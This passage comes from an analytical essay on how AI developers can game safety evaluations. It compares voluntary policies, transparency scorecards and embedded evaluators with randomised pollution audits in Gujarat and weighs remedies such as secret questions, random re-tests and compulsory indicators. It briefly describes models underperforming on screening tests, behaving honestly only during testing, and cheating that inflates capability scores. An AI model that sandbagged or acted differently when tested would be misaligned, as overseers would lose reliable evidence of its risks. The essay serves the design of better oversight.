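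Readers can also check a developer's stated reason for a revision against what the developer does next. In its first annual review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. It then doubled the interval between assessments, saying the extra time would prevent rushed work. This is a reasonable argument, since weak elicitation can hide dangerous abilities, but it would be more convincing if later reports showed better elicitation. Anthropic could also have kept the shorter interval and hired more testers.

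A single loosened rule may correct a mistake, but if most of the important changes loosen the rules, the developer's interests are the simpler explanation. Most of the revisions in the table above loosen the rules, and Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause. Some of the loosened rules were badly designed, though. For example, Anthropic couldn't estimate the sixfold buffer with any confidence.

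MCC revised its rules too, when it stopped requiring countries to pass its corruption indicator, but the countries it assessed did not choose the new rule. An AI company revises a rule that applies to itself, often while privately knowing how its next model is doing. Publishing each revision several months before it takes effect would reduce that advantage. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

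### Did outside scorecards change conduct?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities also grade developers. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether developers disclose information on 100 points, such as the sources of their training data, but no licence, grant or supply of chips depends on the score.

The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but asked developers to submit reports for the second. On average, each developer disclosed information on about 17 points that had not been public before. The researchers' request clearly helped to produce this increase. It was a real improvement because the index measures disclosure, but it did not necessarily make any model safer.

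The average then fell to 40 in December 2025. That edition had new and harder questions and covered some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek, so part of the fall is due to the change in method. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, while IBM reached 95. Nobody can say exactly how much secrecy increased without scores for the same companies on the same questions. Developers that became more open in 2024 had evidently not committed to staying open.

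The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts gives each company a letter grade based on its policies, test results and survey answers.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| Meta | F | D | D |

These grades are hard to compare across editions because the institute changed its indicators and the makeup of its panel. The press also deserves more credit than the index for some of the improvement. In July 2025 the institute credited OpenAI with being the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, but OpenAI had done so after journalists exposed restrictive agreements with departing employees. In the same edition, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential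 catastrophe.

Graders can easily find a published policy, but the company can later withdraw it. Anthropic tied for the best letter grade in December 2025 and dropped its pledge to pause two months later. The World Bank's business rankings influenced governments without offering money, so a scorecard can have influence without a reward. For AI, the clearest evidence of this influence is that developers disclosed information when researchers asked for it in 2024.

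### Evaluators who need the developer's cooperation

METR's findings about Anthropic's private risk report depended on access that Anthropic chose to give. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but developers give it model access and free usage, which it also relies on for its research and engineering.

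The arrangement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

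Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second argument has some merit, since a report meant to warn about acceleration could add to it. But Anthropic would have wanted to protect its trade secrets even without that danger, and readers can't tell which reason applies to each removed passage.

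Two weeks before one of the largest share sales in history, METR nevertheless published its conclusion that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. An evaluator that depends on a developer can therefore still criticize it publicly. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later, but METR's report may not have caused this, because Anthropic had already warned investors that the threshold might be met soon.

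Anthropic's rules bar a formal outside reviewer from having a financial interest in the company, and say the reviewer's income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. These rules are stricter than those the World Bank had when it sold advice to the governments it was ranking. But Anthropic selects the reviewer, subject to the trust's approval. A review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and its executives, board or trust judge that the public report is significantly redacted. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its employees', would see more, but they too need the company's permission.

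## Ways to make gaming harder, and how well they have worked

Anthropic picks the evaluators who review it, and in most industries a company can replace an auditor it dislikes. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when a company can't. Four economists worked on the experiment from 2009 with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, and it is the strongest experiment on any of the remedies for gaming.

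### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the old system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. Hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, although they had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

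The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit and that 73 percent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When engineering colleges measured the same pollutant at the same places, only 19 percent of their readings fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit.

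The second measurement shows that this bunching was gaming, because the colleges' readings would also have bunched if factories had cleaned up just enough to comply. The auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants, probably because it was cheaper to make up a compliant reading than to measure and document a low one. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

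The experiment randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The researchers chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

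False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39 percent of the particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

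The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

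The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit were therefore unlikely to face these penalties after an honest audit. The size of the estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

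The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no plants received the other changes without the bonus for comparison. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

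Gujarat adopted the main changes across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the regulator nor the factory chooses them, and factories pay a fixed price. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the experiment, says the revised scheme also includes re-checks by academics. It attributes the reform partly to unusually broad agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old system wasn't working. Neither organisation gives figures on how accurate the audits have been since. The economists also warned that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

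### What would be different for AI

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year and 34 in the second. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and many of them depend on the same few developers for access. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working inside another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but leave fewer evaluators to assign.

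Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields like financial auditing, where starting with a new client takes extra work. AI evaluators also need time to learn a developer's internal tools, so an evaluator could stay with one developer for, say, two years, as long as the developer couldn't choose the next evaluator.

A bigger difference is that Gujarat's auditors and re-checkers used the same standard procedures to measure pollution. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating. If two honest teams can differ that much, a mismatch doesn't prove that either lied. A bonus for agreement could also make dangerous-capability tests worse. If the re-checkers made little effort to elicit the model's abilities, the auditor would earn the most by making little effort too. It would be better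 to cut the auditor's pay only when the re-checkers find an ability it missed.

Re-checking is in one way easier for AI than for factory emissions. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an honest reading can differ from one taken ten days later. But a developer can store an exact copy of the model it tested, and a second team can test that copy months afterwards.

Finally, the factories responded because the regulator acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten. An accurate report on an AI model will have less effect if the model's developer decides what the result means.

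### Publishing the standard but not the questions

Developers can train on test questions they have seen, so one remedy is to keep the questions secret or replace them often. Vanschoren mentions AI Luminate, a safety benchmark that mixes public and private questions to prevent gaming.

Mixing public and private questions can also reveal gaming. Suppose a benchmark has 500 of each, equally difficult, and a developer trains its model on the public ones. In the experiment with Llama 2, training on reworded questions raised the score by about 31 points. If the score on the public half rose by the same amount, the overall score would rise by only half as much. The gap between the two halves would also reveal the training, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points. Ordinary contamination would be harder to distinguish from chance.

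Private questions don't stay private for long if testers send them to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can record them. Testers have to replace them regularly, which means paying experts to write new ones. Vanschoren recommends reviewing safety benchmarks every six months. New questions also make scores harder to compare over time, as happened when xAI changed its honesty test. Testers can largely fix this by running the old and new questions once on the same model.

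Secrecy has a more serious drawback. A government or company can't work towards requirements it doesn't know, and whoever applies them can favour friends without anyone noticing. Unwritten rules made such favouritism easier at the World Bank.

A regulator can publish the standard without publishing the test questions. It can announce what the test measures, the pass mark, how it will score cheating and how much effort testers must put into elicitation. Driving examiners do much the same when they publish the skills a learner needs but not the route. Developers who want a more honest model then know what to work on, without being given answers that others could use just to raise their scores.

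In Gujarat, auditors knew that each reading had a 20 percent chance of a re-check and that colleges would measure the same pollutants, but they didn't know which readings the colleges would choose. The audits themselves were easier to game, because auditors scheduled their visits in advance and a factory could turn on its pollution-control equipment for the day.

Secret questions can also hide mistakes like those in SWE-bench Verified, because outsiders can't check the questions. Publishing questions when they are retired would help, as would allowing a developer that fails the test to appeal to an independent reviewer who can see the questions. Some questions about biological weapons should stay secret permanently, because they could help an attacker.

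Hidden questions do little at a maximum-score gate, because a developer doesn't need to know them to get a low score through weak elicitation.

### Random re-tests, fines and staff who can speak

Re-testing a model after release can catch a developer that submitted one version and sold another, or that told the model to be honest only during the test. Testers can use ordinary customer accounts so that the developer doesn't know which requests are tests. To test for dangerous capabilities, they also need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. The computing is fairly cheap. At the $10 per run that AISI paid for its longer hacking tests, 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000, not counting staff. The best evidence for random re-checks comes from a trial in Gujarat, which tested them only in combination with other changes.

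Fines for false statements depend on such checks. Suppose a regulator re-tests one model in five, always detects a false score, and lets the developer keep any profit from it. A developer that would gain $10 million by lying has a financial reason to be honest only if the fine is more than $50 million. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which at that rate would deter only lies worth less than $200,000. Lawsuits and damage to reputation also discourage lying, but severe penalties can't do much without detection. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates under the old system, yet almost three readings in ten were false reports of compliance.

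A fine for false statements also doesn't apply to a developer that truthfully reports the result of a weak test, unless the developer must state how it tested the model.

Employees may know about a better result or a test harness that their company did not disclose. Protecting employees who report this has little downside for the public, although a company may fear leaks of trade secrets. No experiment has tested whether protection reduces gaming, but the World Bank case shows why it might, since staff there raised their concerns with management only after the official they feared had left.

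In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it said were breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a legal right to talk to a regulator is of limited use if employees don't know whether it also covers talking to an evaluator their company invited.

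### Several indicators instead of one

A developer that must pass several tests can't get through by gaming only one. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence based on five scores: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A system gets the licence only if every score reaches its threshold. In safety-critical uses, the low end of each score's uncertainty range must also reach its threshold. Because the rule sets a minimum for every score, it makes sense only if a high risk score means low risk.

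Requiring applicants to pass every test blocks some gaming but also fails some honest applicants. If results are independent, a developer with a 50 percent chance of gaming each of five tests has about a 3 percent chance of gaming all five, while a safe system with a 90 percent chance of passing each test has only a 59 percent chance of passing them all. Separate pass marks also encourage applicants to game whichever test they are failing, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example. The most favourable study of MCC's scorecard found improvement on its compulsory corruption indicator, which offers some support for making indicators compulsory.

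Saparning's licence would also rely on cryptographic fingerprints, which reveal whether anyone has altered a document since the application. Such fingerprints would have made it harder to change China's figures at the World Bank unnoticed. They don't reveal whether a document was already false when the developer submitted it. The paper only proposes the design and reports no results from using it.

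Vanschoren's study for the EU's Joint Research Centre proposes testing in two stages. All general-purpose models would first take a cheap set of capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a capability threshold, show warning signs in those checks or are used in high-risk fields such as medicine would go on to more expensive safety tests. This saves money, but it gives developers a reason to make their models underperform in the first stage so that they can skip the second.

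The study recommends basing the systemic-risk label on a "combination" of capability and harmful tendencies, without fully settling how the two would combine. That choice strongly affects how easily a developer could avoid the label by gaming the tests. Suppose a developer has a 30 percent chance of gaming each test, independently. If a bad result on either test is enough for the label, the developer has to game both, which works 9 percent of the time. If the label requires bad results on both, the developer only has to game one, which works 51 percent of the time. The first rule would label more of the dangerous models, but also more of the harmless ones.

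Compute isn't one of the study's two triggers, but it would make a good addition. Developers get around a compute limit mostly by training a model differently, and around a capability test mostly by testing it badly. If a model above 10²⁵ FLOP had to take the full safety tests whatever its initial scores, underperforming on the initial tests would no longer help its developer. The capability tests could still catch efficient models below the limit. Nobody has tried this combination as a gate, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives.

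### Smaller steps instead of a cliff

A regulator can also make less depend on any one point of a test score. Suppose passing a test is worth $100 million to a developer. With a single pass mark, a developer one point short would gain $100 million from that point. If its permissions grew gradually over 20 points, perhaps by letting it serve more customers or offer more of the model's abilities, each point would be worth $5 million. The developer would have less reason to game the test for one more point, but developers anywhere in the 20-point range would have some reason to game it.

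Gavi's vaccination payments did not jump at any threshold, and governments still overreported. In Gujarat, penalties rose with the size of the violation, which gave the dirtiest factories a strong reason to clean up once the audits were honest, but gave factories just over the limit little reason to get under it. Graded consequences probably work best for harms that grow gradually. They make less sense for a model that can help build a biological weapon, because releasing it to half as many people offers little protection.

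### What developers and governments have adopted

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic went further than OpenAI in keeping the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to.

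Those terms came after some argument. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' sources. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Anthropic's evaluators with less access still have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

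UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the researchers to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Those inspectors work for the government and can't be sent home by the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The arrangement is still better than reviewing a report that the developer has written. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

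Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, while nonprofits would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

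OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they will get, including source code, training data, unreleased models and conversations with researchers. But the projects are short and narrow. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

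thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The terms do contain one useful protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

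Governments have added their own requirements, some of them weak. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't settle who pays the auditor or what access the auditor gets. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Unless a law says otherwise, a company that needs an audit hires and pays the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. California's registry of AI auditors could make it easier to exclude dishonest ones, but it doesn't assign auditors to developers or change who pays them.

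| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's pollution audits since 2015 | Software, at random | The factory, at a fixed price | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from donations | Yes |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | OpenAI | METR takes no payment; terms for the others may differ | Yes |
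| White House accord | The developer | Unsettled | Yes |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer, by default | The developer, by default | No |
| California's auditor registry | The developer, by default | The developer, by default | Depends on the law that requires the audit |
| European Commission evaluations | The Commission | The Commission | No, and it can face a fine |

Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest to taking the choice away from the developer. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can use this power to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the developer's information isn't enough. Neither ground clearly covers random re-checks of developers whose paperwork looks fine, which is the kind of check Gujarat's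 auditors had to expect.
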